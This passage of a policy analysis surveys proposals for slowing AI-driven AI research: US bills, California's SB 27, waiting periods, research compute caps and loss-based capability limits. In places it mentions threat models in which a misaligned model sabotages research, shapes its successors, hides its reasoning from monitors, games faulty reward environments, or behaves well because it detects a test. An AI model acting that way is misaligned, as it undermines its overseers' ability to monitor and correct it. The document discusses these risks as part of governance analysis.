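|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Whether to approve an advanced model before release | Approval concerns release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft), Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | Government evaluators inside the companies | What safety standards models must meet, and whether to block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous | Testing comes before internal as well as external deployment |
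| FRONTIER Act (revised), Representative Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | Whether to block a dangerous model, without binding federal safety standards | July version: large developers report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |

The MONITOR Act, which Schiff announced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would put the informal practice of 2026 into law. When officials are unsure or slow, a requirement for approval keeps a model off the market until they agree, while a power to block lets it go on sale unless they intervene. But if a company needs approval only to release a model, it can still use an unapproved one for its own research. It might even have more reason to do so, because the model would earn nothing from customers before approval.

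Representatives Jay Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act as a bipartisan bill on 23 July with four cosponsors, seven weeks after a longer discussion draft appeared, according to the LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The bill as introduced required large developers to report catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from internal use, and set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, as the Office of Representative Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) explains. A year-long violation could cost $365 million, far more than under California's law. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised bill.

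The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that directly addresses AI research. Its draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing frontier models. CAISI could also require specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let the agency ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect third parties.

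A limit on growth would be harder to apply than a decision about one release. METR's estimates of how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated varied widely with the method, and a company accused of exceeding its limit would argue for the method that gave the lowest figure. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a narrower bill that Representative Whitesides's office has described, would give regulators better evidence without letting them block anything. It would let federal evaluators ask companies for internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work AI completes without human review. It would also require federal tests before deployment to measure whether a model can do AI research on its own.

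Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. If it became law in January 2027, those provisions would start in July 2028. In those 18 months, a company improving its models at twice its earlier pace would make as much progress as it previously made in three years. The AI Futures Project forecasts that AI research will be automated before July 2028.

The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. In the announcement from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs describes this authority as a way to stop models that "pose a serious and immediate danger". The authority would suit an event like the attack on Hugging Face much better than a gradual rise in the pace of research.

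None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and Beyer was still asking experts to comment on the text in November. Bills also lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### How dangerous a model must be

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill with a much stricter test for blocking a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of a catastrophe, defined much as in California's SB 53. Independent evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department.

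Anthropic's draft bill covers "use" broadly enough to include internal deployment, but a fast pace of AI research would not by itself justify blocking a model. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. A law can have that effect if it replaces broad powers, such as export controls, with a short list of permitted grounds for blocking a release. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after safety advocates objected.

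The case for a strict test is that every blocked release does some harm, so officials should have to show why blocking it is necessary. This is difficult because the danger from faster AI research is indirect. A harmless model may help a company build a dangerous one, perhaps two generations later. By the time anyone can show an imminent risk of catastrophe, the research that caused it is over. In September a coalition of advocacy groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) therefore asked the Senate for broader measures, including binding government standards and independent examination of models before companies deploy them internally or externally.

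### Objections to blocking powers

Much of the criticism of the June interventions concerned how officials made their decisions. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "the worst version" of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after the release. Both complaints are well supported, since Commerce gave Anthropic no published standard to meet and intervened three days after Fable went on sale.

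But many of the critics want to improve the blocking power rather than abolish it. Anthropic itself supports letting the government block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to a statement in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). The government could still reasonably keep its test questions secret, since developers could train their models on them if they were published. That risk doesn't justify hiding who makes the decision, how long it may take or how a company can appeal.

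Political misuse is harder to guard against. The Center for American Progress notes that the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Department of Defense had tried to designate a "supply chain risk". It imagines a president giving one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election, or approving the product of a company in which the president's family has invested. The James Madison Institute warns that any government that can block a company's revenue can extract concessions, which could include limits on a model's output.

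Conner proposes a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. These safeguards would improve on private requests, which leave courts little to review. They would be less useful against short delays, because a lawsuit could easily last longer than the restrictions. Commerce lifted its controls on Anthropic after 18 days. The SAFE AI Act would also give the decision to the Commerce Secretary, who signed the June letter. Independent testers, as in the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills, would at least give the public a second opinion if they could publish their findings.

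Officials may also lack the expertise to judge frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one proposed framework, argues that approval before release would constrain companies only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model. An agency that fell behind would either delay safe models or approve models it hadn't properly examined. In partial reply, the commentary argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government team could test their models faster and more independently than a private auditing industry built from nothing. Examining internal use would be a larger job, however, because internal models change often.

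Opponents of licensing also argue that it would help China. RANE warned that the June interventions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell rival models abroad. Delays of 12 and 18 days are weak evidence of lasting damage, but a system that required approval for every release could cause longer delays.

Finally, a company could challenge a blocking power in court. A statute would remove the main weakness of the June letter, its reliance on rules that Congress did not write for AI, but would not settle whether publishing a model's weights is speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers that question open and argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal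 government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Speed also matters more for those models, because a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, whereas Anthropic could switch Fable off.

The free-speech objection seems weaker for internal deployment, because a company that runs a model on its own computers to design experiments is not publishing the model. A law restricting internal use might therefore be easier to defend in court than one restricting release, though it would be harder to enforce.

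## Waiting periods before a new model may do AI research

A waiting period is the restriction on internal use that most directly targets the feedback loop. After training a new model, a company may test and sell it, but for a set time may not use it for AI research. Its researchers keep using older models in the meantime.

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues suggested that only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier should be allowed to do AI research or help with it. A misaligned model that could sabotage research or give its successor its own goals would have no chance to do so for nine months after its training. The public would also probably get new models before the developer's own researchers could use them, which would reverse the usual order. A waiting period should also appeal to people who doubt that AI research will accelerate out of control. If they are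 right and each new model is only slightly better at research than the last, the wait would slow research only a little.

Some sources call this waiting period a deployment lag. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes it from a freeze, which bars every model above a fixed capability level from AI research. Under a lag, the models researchers may use keep improving but stay some months behind the best ones.

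### Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's 14 days

Amodei (2026) endorsed the idea on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines five principles for legislation on frontier AI: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit is a waiting period. In a passage that Häggström quotes, Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. During that time, nobody could use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models.

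Anthropic adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time.

Anthropic also postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. Amodei said no incident had prompted it. The delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number suggests that Anthropic had a lot of security work to catch up on, though it could have looked for those issues without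 a delay.

METR had about 14 days to test Claude Mythos 5.1, so a 14-day waiting period could allow one short outside evaluation but would not allow a thorough review. METR gave its judgement on Anthropic's July models after 113 days, by which time even a 90-day wait would have ended.

The effect of a waiting period also depends on which models it covers. Anthropic's commitment covers models that advance the frontier, and Amodei's proposed law covers those that are significantly more capable. A company that improved its model slightly every week could argue that no single update qualified, even if three months of updates amounted to a new generation.

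### How much time a wait buys

Häggström calculates the longest delay that Anthropic's 14-day waiting period could cause. He supposes that once recursive self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude will bring AI to the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. If no progress happened during any of the waits, they would delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He considers even this estimate generous, because there may be far fewer than six generations.

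The real delay would be smaller because older models keep working during each wait. Suppose research goes at speed r₁ with the old model and r₂ with the new one. In a wait of W days, the company completes research that would have taken W × r₁/r₂ days with the new model. So the wait costs it only

delay = W × (1 − r₁/r₂)

If each model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before, a 14-day wait delays research by less than five days, and six waits delay it by 28 days. If each model is only 1.1 times as fast, six waits delay it by about eight days. The total delay approaches 84 days only if each new model is so much better that work done with its predecessor during the wait adds little by comparison.

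This formula holds as long as a new model takes longer to build than the waiting period. Once models arrive faster than that, the wait has a much stronger effect. In the runaway case, the gaps between models would shrink towards zero without a wait. A 90-day wait prevents this, because research in any 90-day period can use only models that existed before the period began. Progress could still become extremely fast.

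Using the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The estimates are based on a wait that starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. A 14-day wait that stayed in force throughout the takeoff would delay the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

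In both cases, the delay to full automation is about as long as a single wait, which is consistent with research continuing in the meantime. The estimates are medians of wide distributions, from a group that expects AI research to accelerate sharply. If progress were slower, each model would be closer in ability to its predecessor, so a wait would achieve less.

Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay looks much weaker. In the same forecasting model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The company's other research continues during the delay, so pretraining can use better methods when it starts. A 14-day rule for every new model therefore slows AI down more than a single six-week delay.

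Häggström objects that all of this is far too little. He also objects that Amodei wants the longer waits but won't adopt them without guarantees that competitors will do the same. Häggström thinks a company that is on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay the disaster, whatever its competitors do. Amodei's response to general calls for a halt is that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland, whose position is between the two, calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and useful as practice, but believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

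The figures support the critics on the length of the delay. In September, Amodei argued that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project's estimates suggest that his waiting period of 60 to 90 days would provide two months before AI research is fully automated. A waiting period could provide the time he asked for only if the agency made it much longer or combined it with other limits. Whether a company should stop altogether is a separate question that depends on how likely one thinks a disaster is.

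### California's SB 27

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would make a waiting period compulsory in California. Senator Josh Becker introduced the bill on 7 December 2026 (Becker, *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*) and presented it at a joint press conference with the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). Lawmakers introduced several other AI bills at the same time. AB 1 would strengthen SB 53 and add embedded evaluators, and SB 11 would impose an outright moratorium (Mowshowitz, 2026, *RTFB*).

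The table follows *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support the bill and advised the Secure AI Project, one of its co-sponsors.

| Part of SB 27 | Terms | Start | Still blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, counting computing power and staff pay | 1 April 2027 | |
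| Waiting period | No use of a frontier model for frontier AI research until a set time after its weights last changed | 1 April 2027 | Length of the wait |
| Research compute cap | A maximum share of computing power for frontier AI research | 1 April 2027 | The share |
| Regulator's powers | The Office of Emergency Services may limit the rate of AI progress in other ways, or set a minimum share of computing power for safety | July 2027 | Any such limits |
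| Public reports | Model capabilities, staff surveys on how much AI helps, and the use of computing power | Independent verification from 1 October 2028 | |
| Penalties | Court orders, and fines per violation per day of up to $1 million or a share of global annual revenue, whichever is greater | | The share of revenue |

SB 27's coverage test closes two gaps in SB 53. SB 53 places most of its duties on companies with high revenue, but SB 27 counts research spending, so it could cover a company that keeps its models to itself and sells nothing. SB 27 also has a lower computing threshold, so it could cover a company whose best model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which is too few for SB 53 to apply.

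During the wait, a company may train the model further, evaluate it, serve it to customers and run it for safety and security. It may not use the model internally to automate frontier AI research, or use the model's outputs to materially improve the architecture or training process of frontier models. Without the second prohibition, a company could ask its new model for a better training method and have an older model carry it out.

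The wait runs from the last change to the model's weights, so even a minor round of fine-tuning restarts it. A company would probably leave one copy of the model unchanged until the wait was over and keep training another. Meanwhile, it could make the first copy more useful by giving it better tools or running more instances of it, since neither changes the weights.

The rule would also take effect abruptly. If legislators chose a 90-day waiting period and the rule took effect on 1 April, researchers would lose the use of every frontier model whose weights had changed since 1 January. They would have to go back to versions from the previous year.

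The blanks in the bill make its penalties hard to judge. At $1 million a day, a company that ignored all of a 60-day wait would risk a fine of $60 million for one continuing violation, which a leading developer might accept to stay ahead. If the missing share of revenue were 0.1%, a company with annual revenue of $50 billion would risk $50 million a day. A court order could matter more than either fine, because a judge could tell the company to stop using the model for research. No state law now lets officials obtain such an order on the ground that a model is speeding up research. Only the Attorney General could bring a case under the bill, which has no criminal penalties.

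Lifland and colleagues think the bill might, "quite optimistically", gain a year or so. The compute cap would cause most of the immediate slowdown, while the waiting period would matter more once AI had taken over the research, so elifland and romeo favour combining the two. They think caps are about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better, and would push for whichever proved much easier to pass.

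The bill may take effect too late. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches the best human AI researchers is May 2027, a month after the bill's main provisions would start, and his co-authors' dates are later that year. That start date is ambitious, because California's legislative session begins in earnest only on 4 January and new statutes normally take effect the following January. An earlier start generally requires an urgency clause and a two-thirds vote in both houses.

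Mowshowitz endorses the bill but writes that he would not have a year ago, because he feared officials would apply such powers badly or too aggressively. He changed his mind because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. This reason for accepting a worse law sooner is only as strong as his forecast. Someone who expects AI research to accelerate slowly would have good reason to fill in the bill's blanks and settle the means of verification before it passes.

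Federal law could also override the bill. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* reports that a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would impose a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Nobody has formally introduced the draft. Amodei opposes broad pre-emption of this kind. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that federal rules should mainly be a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

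### Ways round the waiting period

The biggest weakness of SB 27, according to Lifland and colleagues, is that models trained with less than 10²⁵ operations are exempt from both the waiting period and the compute cap. A company could train a new model just below the threshold and use it for AI research the same day. Lifland and colleagues believe training methods are already improving fast enough for such a model to outperform larger models old enough to be allowed under a waiting period of several months.

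Whether they are right depends on how large the older models are and how fast methods improve. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations can match an older one trained with 3 × 10²⁵ once methods are three times as efficient. In the example in Anthropic's safety policy, that efficiency gain takes a year at the ordinary pace, but four months if overall progress becomes twice as fast while computing power grows as before. The exemption would therefore do the most damage in the circumstances the bill is meant to address. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising it.

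The same threshold affects which companies the bill covers, because only spending on research involving models above 10²⁵ operations counts toward the $1 billion. A company that moved enough of its research to smaller models might escape the bill's limits altogether.

Research can also move to other firms. A startup too small for the bill to cover could use a frontier developer's newest model for AI research as soon as the model went on sale, and the startup's work would not count towards the developer's compute cap. The developer might then obtain the results, for instance by buying the startup or licensing its methods. Legislators could extend the wait to external use, which elifland and romeo call a uniform lag. But if customers could still buy the model for other purposes, the developer would have to police how they used it. That seems possible to some extent, since Anthropic's Fable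 model already had safeguards against customers using it for frontier AI development.

A company might also break the rule. Companies' reports would not need independent verification until October 2028, 18 months after the limits took effect, and the regulator would have no power to audit before then. In the meantime, the state would rely largely on companies' own reports and on employees who came forward. A waiting period is also hard to check, because a company could run the forbidden model on computers that nobody monitors. Lifland (2026) therefore argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even a delay on internal use requires a verified account of how the company uses its computing power.

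### Where restricted research begins

Even an inspector who could see everything a model did would have to decide which of it counted as AI research. Amodei describes a spectrum. At one end are routine tasks that AI companies have used models for over the years, such as making calculations on their chips more efficient or writing code to filter data. At the other end, a model builds its successor, which builds the next, without human intervention or understanding. He wants to draw a principled line somewhere in between.

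Under a waiting period, a new model may not do any AI research until the period ends, after which it may do any kind. Nobody has to decide how much automation is too much, but someone still has to decide which of a company's uses of a new model count as AI research.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, is working on where to draw such lines. In August it set up a research programme on recursive self-improvement, with an $875,000 grant and the Future of Life Institute as its partner (*IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the programme's leader, Jackson, separates routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and considers which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Looking at configurations is sensible because the same model might correct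 a few lines of code for an engineer who checks the result, or spend a night running experiments and choosing which ones to pursue.

*How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system changing itself or its successor with no people involved at any step, from suggesting the change to testing and adopting it. This describes the extreme case well but would make a poor legal trigger. A company could avoid meeting the definition by having an employee approve each change, even if the employee didn't understand it. The definition also leaves out most of the current speed-up. According to Anthropic figures cited in the paper, AI leads 26% of the company's AI research, so people still lead the rest.

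A graded scheme would cover more of the middle. Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), an article on a Chinese business and technology site, proposes five levels:

1. Ordinary research assistance needs no extra limits.
2. A system that automatically optimises towards a fixed goal must run in isolation, and the company must keep logs.
3. A system that forms its own hypotheses and changes its own structure faces limits on its resources and compulsory outside tests.
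4. A system that does most of the research needs a special licence and continuous auditing.
5. Full recursive self-improvement without supervision is banned in principle, and any experiment requires the highest level of security and a joint international assessment.

The scheme also aims to prevent any one system from carrying out the whole research cycle. Different systems or people would handle different stages, and a person would have to approve every major change. This is more precise than a single line between routine help and research, but an agent's level depends on how it is being used, which usually only the company would know. An agent could be at the first level while an engineer directs it and at the third an hour later, when the engineer has left it to choose the next experiment.

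SB 27's waiting period applies to automating frontier AI research and to "materially" improving architectures or training processes. Lifland and colleagues think this definition is good but may be too vague to enforce. Suppose a new model repairs the software that assigns jobs to a company's chips. Customers get faster answers, and researchers' experiments finish sooner. Or suppose a safety team uses the model to find out why it ignores instructions, and the fix also makes the next model a better research assistant. The bill permits safety work during the wait, but it is unclear how much it permits when that work also improves capabilities.

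In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) would classify work as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. The category includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and any internal use of AI that supports these. They concede that they can't define it crisply and that there are many edge cases, but they think the exact wording matters little as long as a company can't gain much capability from work it classifies as something else.

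Such a strict rule is harder to evade, but it would keep the newest models out of some of the safety research where they are most needed. In their August proposal, Lifland and colleagues preferred exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop these if they proved too complicated or too easy to abuse.

How broadly legislators should define AI research depends partly on the length of the wait. If the wait is 14 days, a company loses little by keeping a new model away from every doubtful task, so legislators could choose a broad definition and spare inspectors most of the arguments over what counts. A nine-month wait would delay much more useful work, including safety work, and give companies a much stronger reason to argue that their models' work is routine.

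## Limits on research computing power and on capability

A waiting period restricts which models a company may use for AI research. A research compute cap restricts how much computing power may go into making models more capable, regardless of which models are used in the research. A capability limit restricts how capable the next model may become. California's SB 27 would combine a cap with its waiting period. OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly debated a capability limit.

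### How a compute cap works

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen published a detailed proposal for a cap on research computing power. A company would log every job on its chips, convert the hours into a common unit (newer chips do more work per hour) and sort the jobs by purpose. The cap would cover any work that improves capabilities, including the use of coding agents and other models to support it. Customers' use of a model wouldn't count unless the company fed the results back into training.

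The proposal includes an example of how a fictional company might divide its computing power before and after a cut. The shares are rounded.

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research on capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

About 70% of the computing power that leaves capabilities research goes to customers. Because the company can sell that computing power, a cap on research computing power should cost it less than a pause would, as long as customers want to buy that much more.

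In August, Lifland and colleagues proposed minimum shares for other uses instead of a maximum for research. Companies would, for example, use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and at least 25% for safety work, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Auditors would check that the company had published all the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions, so they wouldn't have to decide whether a project was really about safety. A company could still use that share for capabilities research, but its competitors could copy the results.

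### Where the one-year estimate comes from

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They aren't very confident in any detail of their proposal, and they think a year would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to set up a more durable system.

An equation in an economic model shows why the delay might be about that long. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, based his numbers on a worked example from the AI Futures Project, which also published the cap proposal. He models a takeoff, the period between AI that can automate coding and AI that beats top experts. In the model, AI capabilities advance at the rate

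pace = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Here K is the company's total computing power and x is the share it spends on capabilities research. F is the capability of its best model, and φ(F) is how productive research is with that model's help. Gan's baseline value for ε is 1/2, so a company with a quarter of the computing power advances half as fast. Other researchers use similar values. For example, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) assumes that 3.5 times as much computing power makes research about 1.9 times faster, which implies almost the same exponent.

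Cutting the research share from 64% to 15% multiplies the pace by the square root of 15/64, or about 0.48. If the company's computing power stayed constant, Gan's baseline takeoff of 18 months would last about 37 months. But Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so the amount available for research would grow even under the cap. After about 12.5 months, the company would have as much computing power for research as it had just before the cap. From then on it would follow its original path 12.5 months late, except that the progress it had made in the meantime would reduce the delay to about nine months.

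The table shows how the delay changes when one assumption changes and the takeoff without a cap still lasts 18 months.

| Assumption | Delay from a 15% cap |
|---|---|
| Baseline: research share of 64% before the cap, computing power doubles every 6 months, ε = 0.5 | 9.1 months |
| Research share of 50% before the cap | 7.4 months |
| ε = 0.3, so research depends less on computing power | 6.5 months |
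| ε = 0.7, so research depends more on computing power | 10.6 months |
| Computing power doubles every 12 months | 12.4 months |
| Computing power doesn't grow | 19.2 months |

An estimate of about a year is therefore reasonable but somewhat optimistic on Gan's baseline assumptions. The growth of computing power matters most, so a regulator who wanted a lasting slowdown would have to keep lowering the percentage or limit the total computing power used for research.

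All of these figures assume that research slows down smoothly as computing power becomes scarcer. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tested part of that assumption by estimating how much computing power went into developing 36 pretraining improvements. Barnett doubted that limits on computing power would achieve much by themselves. If many good ideas need only small experiments, ε is lower and a cap delays progress less. But he also found that the computing power required doubled every year among improvements that used significant resources, so a cap may restrict future research more than it would have restricted past research.

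*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) is more favourable to restraint. In its model, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of time horizons, the length of the tasks that AI can complete. That slowdown would last as long as computing power kept growing more slowly, whereas a cap reduces research's share of computing power only once. The model also assumes that better software alone cannot set off runaway progress, so it leaves out the case that a cap is mainly supposed to prevent.

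### Caps compared with waiting periods

A cap on research computing power slows research from the first day, because every experiment needs chips, whether people or AI systems design it. During a waiting period, by contrast, older models can carry on the work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's takeoff model and estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The 126-day delay from a 60-day wait is about a third of the one-year delay estimated for a 15% cap, although the two estimates come from separate exercises.

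A cap on research computing power still works after AI has taken over the research, because the computing power the AI uses counts towards the limit. However, a company can use its whole allowance to run its newest model. If that model is misaligned, it can start influencing its successors immediately, though with less computing power than it would have without the cap. A waiting period before new models can be used for research would prevent it from starting so soon.

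A company would gain little by cheating on a cap unless it cheated on a large scale. If it secretly diverted a twentieth of its computing power to research, raising research's share from 15% to 20%, it would progress only about 15% faster under Gan's equation. It could break a waiting period with far fewer chips, for instance by letting one team ask the new model which experiments to run.

A company can exceed a cap on research computing power without anyone lying. Dean and Larsen are particularly worried about companies classifying capabilities research as something else, or using outside computing power that nobody counts. A cap requires a company to classify everything it runs, while a waiting period requires it to classify only the work its new models do.

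### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

Both policies slow the work that goes into AI progress. A capability limit instead applies to the result, so it needs a measure of how capable a model is. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed pretraining loss as the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The post, dated 22 November, included figures that AI companies usually keep secret.

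During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. The loss measures how badly it does this. It is the average of −ln p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. When p is 50%, −ln p is 0.69; at 90% it is 0.11, and at 100% it is zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of two, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

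A model predicts better when it has learned more about what the text describes, so a lower loss tends to mean a more capable model. Loss also stays useful for longer than benchmarks do. Companies can calculate it before the rest of training, and it may give warning of new abilities for which nobody has written a test.

In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki says he wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". No developer would go past the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. One of his examples is a successor to current monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes as it works. Later limits would have their own milestones.

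He expects further transformative capabilities when the loss on OpenAI's test data falls to between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that OpenAI had an unreleased model at 0.732 in November. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast as from 2022 to 2025. At that rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months after the November model and 0.68 after about four months. Developers who wanted a limit at 0.70 would therefore have had to agree on it by early 2027.

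Companies would also need to measure loss in the same way. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, so each token is easier to predict and the loss per token is lower. Davidmanheim points out that a naive comparison would therefore put Anthropic much closer to any fixed limit. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference, but the companies also use different test data. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think an outside organisation could easily create a shared dataset.

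### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December and published Anthropic's own loss figures. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

The most serious problem is that pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns later, through reinforcement learning. At that stage the model attempts tasks such as coding and science problems, and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3, 0.876 against 0.902, but scored only 137 against o3's 149. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the much stronger o3. Twelve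 points is a large gap, since Epoch AI found that the best scores on its own index had been rising by 14 points a year.

OpenAI's history supports Kaplan on this point. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go below GPT-4's loss, OpenAI could still have made most of its progress up to late 2025. Such a limit may also miss more progress now than it would have then. Lambert's *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning now generally uses more computing power than pretraining does.

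Pachocki himself had listed advances outside pretraining as a problem, and he never proposed using perplexity alone. But Kaplan also argues that a loss limit would change how companies train their models. A company that had reached the limit would keep its existing pretrained model, or choose a smaller and cheaper one, and put more of its computing power into reinforcement learning. It might move some next-token prediction into that stage, where the limit wouldn't apply.

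Kaplan thinks this could produce more dangerous models. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in how one awards points can teach a model to maximise its score by any means available. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan linked some recent incidents to faulty environments. He also compared four models that had gone through reinforcement learning at the same time. Anthropic's automated tests found less misaligned behaviour in the larger, better pretrained models, with scores falling from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2.

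Kaplan acknowledges that this evidence is weak. It covers only four models, and Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising tests, so it may have behaved well because it detected the test. OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan replies that better pretraining also produces better monitors. The data don't show which kind of training is riskier, but they suggest that developers shouldn't limit one and leave the other unrestricted.

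His remaining objection is that companies could make their loss look worse without harming their products. For example, they could change the training schedule in the final stage of pretraining, or train for something other than predicting the next token. Larsen and colleagues give a deliberately silly example in which a company builds a model that assigns the letter Z zero probability, which makes its loss infinite on any test data containing a Z. Auditors would notice this, but subtler changes might also have a legitimate purpose. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a company gives up almost nothing by manipulating it. In contrast, a company can lower its score on an index of finished models only by making its product worse or hiding what the product can do.

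A limit based on such an index would account for gains from reinforcement learning, but it would apply later than a limit based on loss, because a company can't test the finished model until it has built it. Kaplan therefore wants to keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research.

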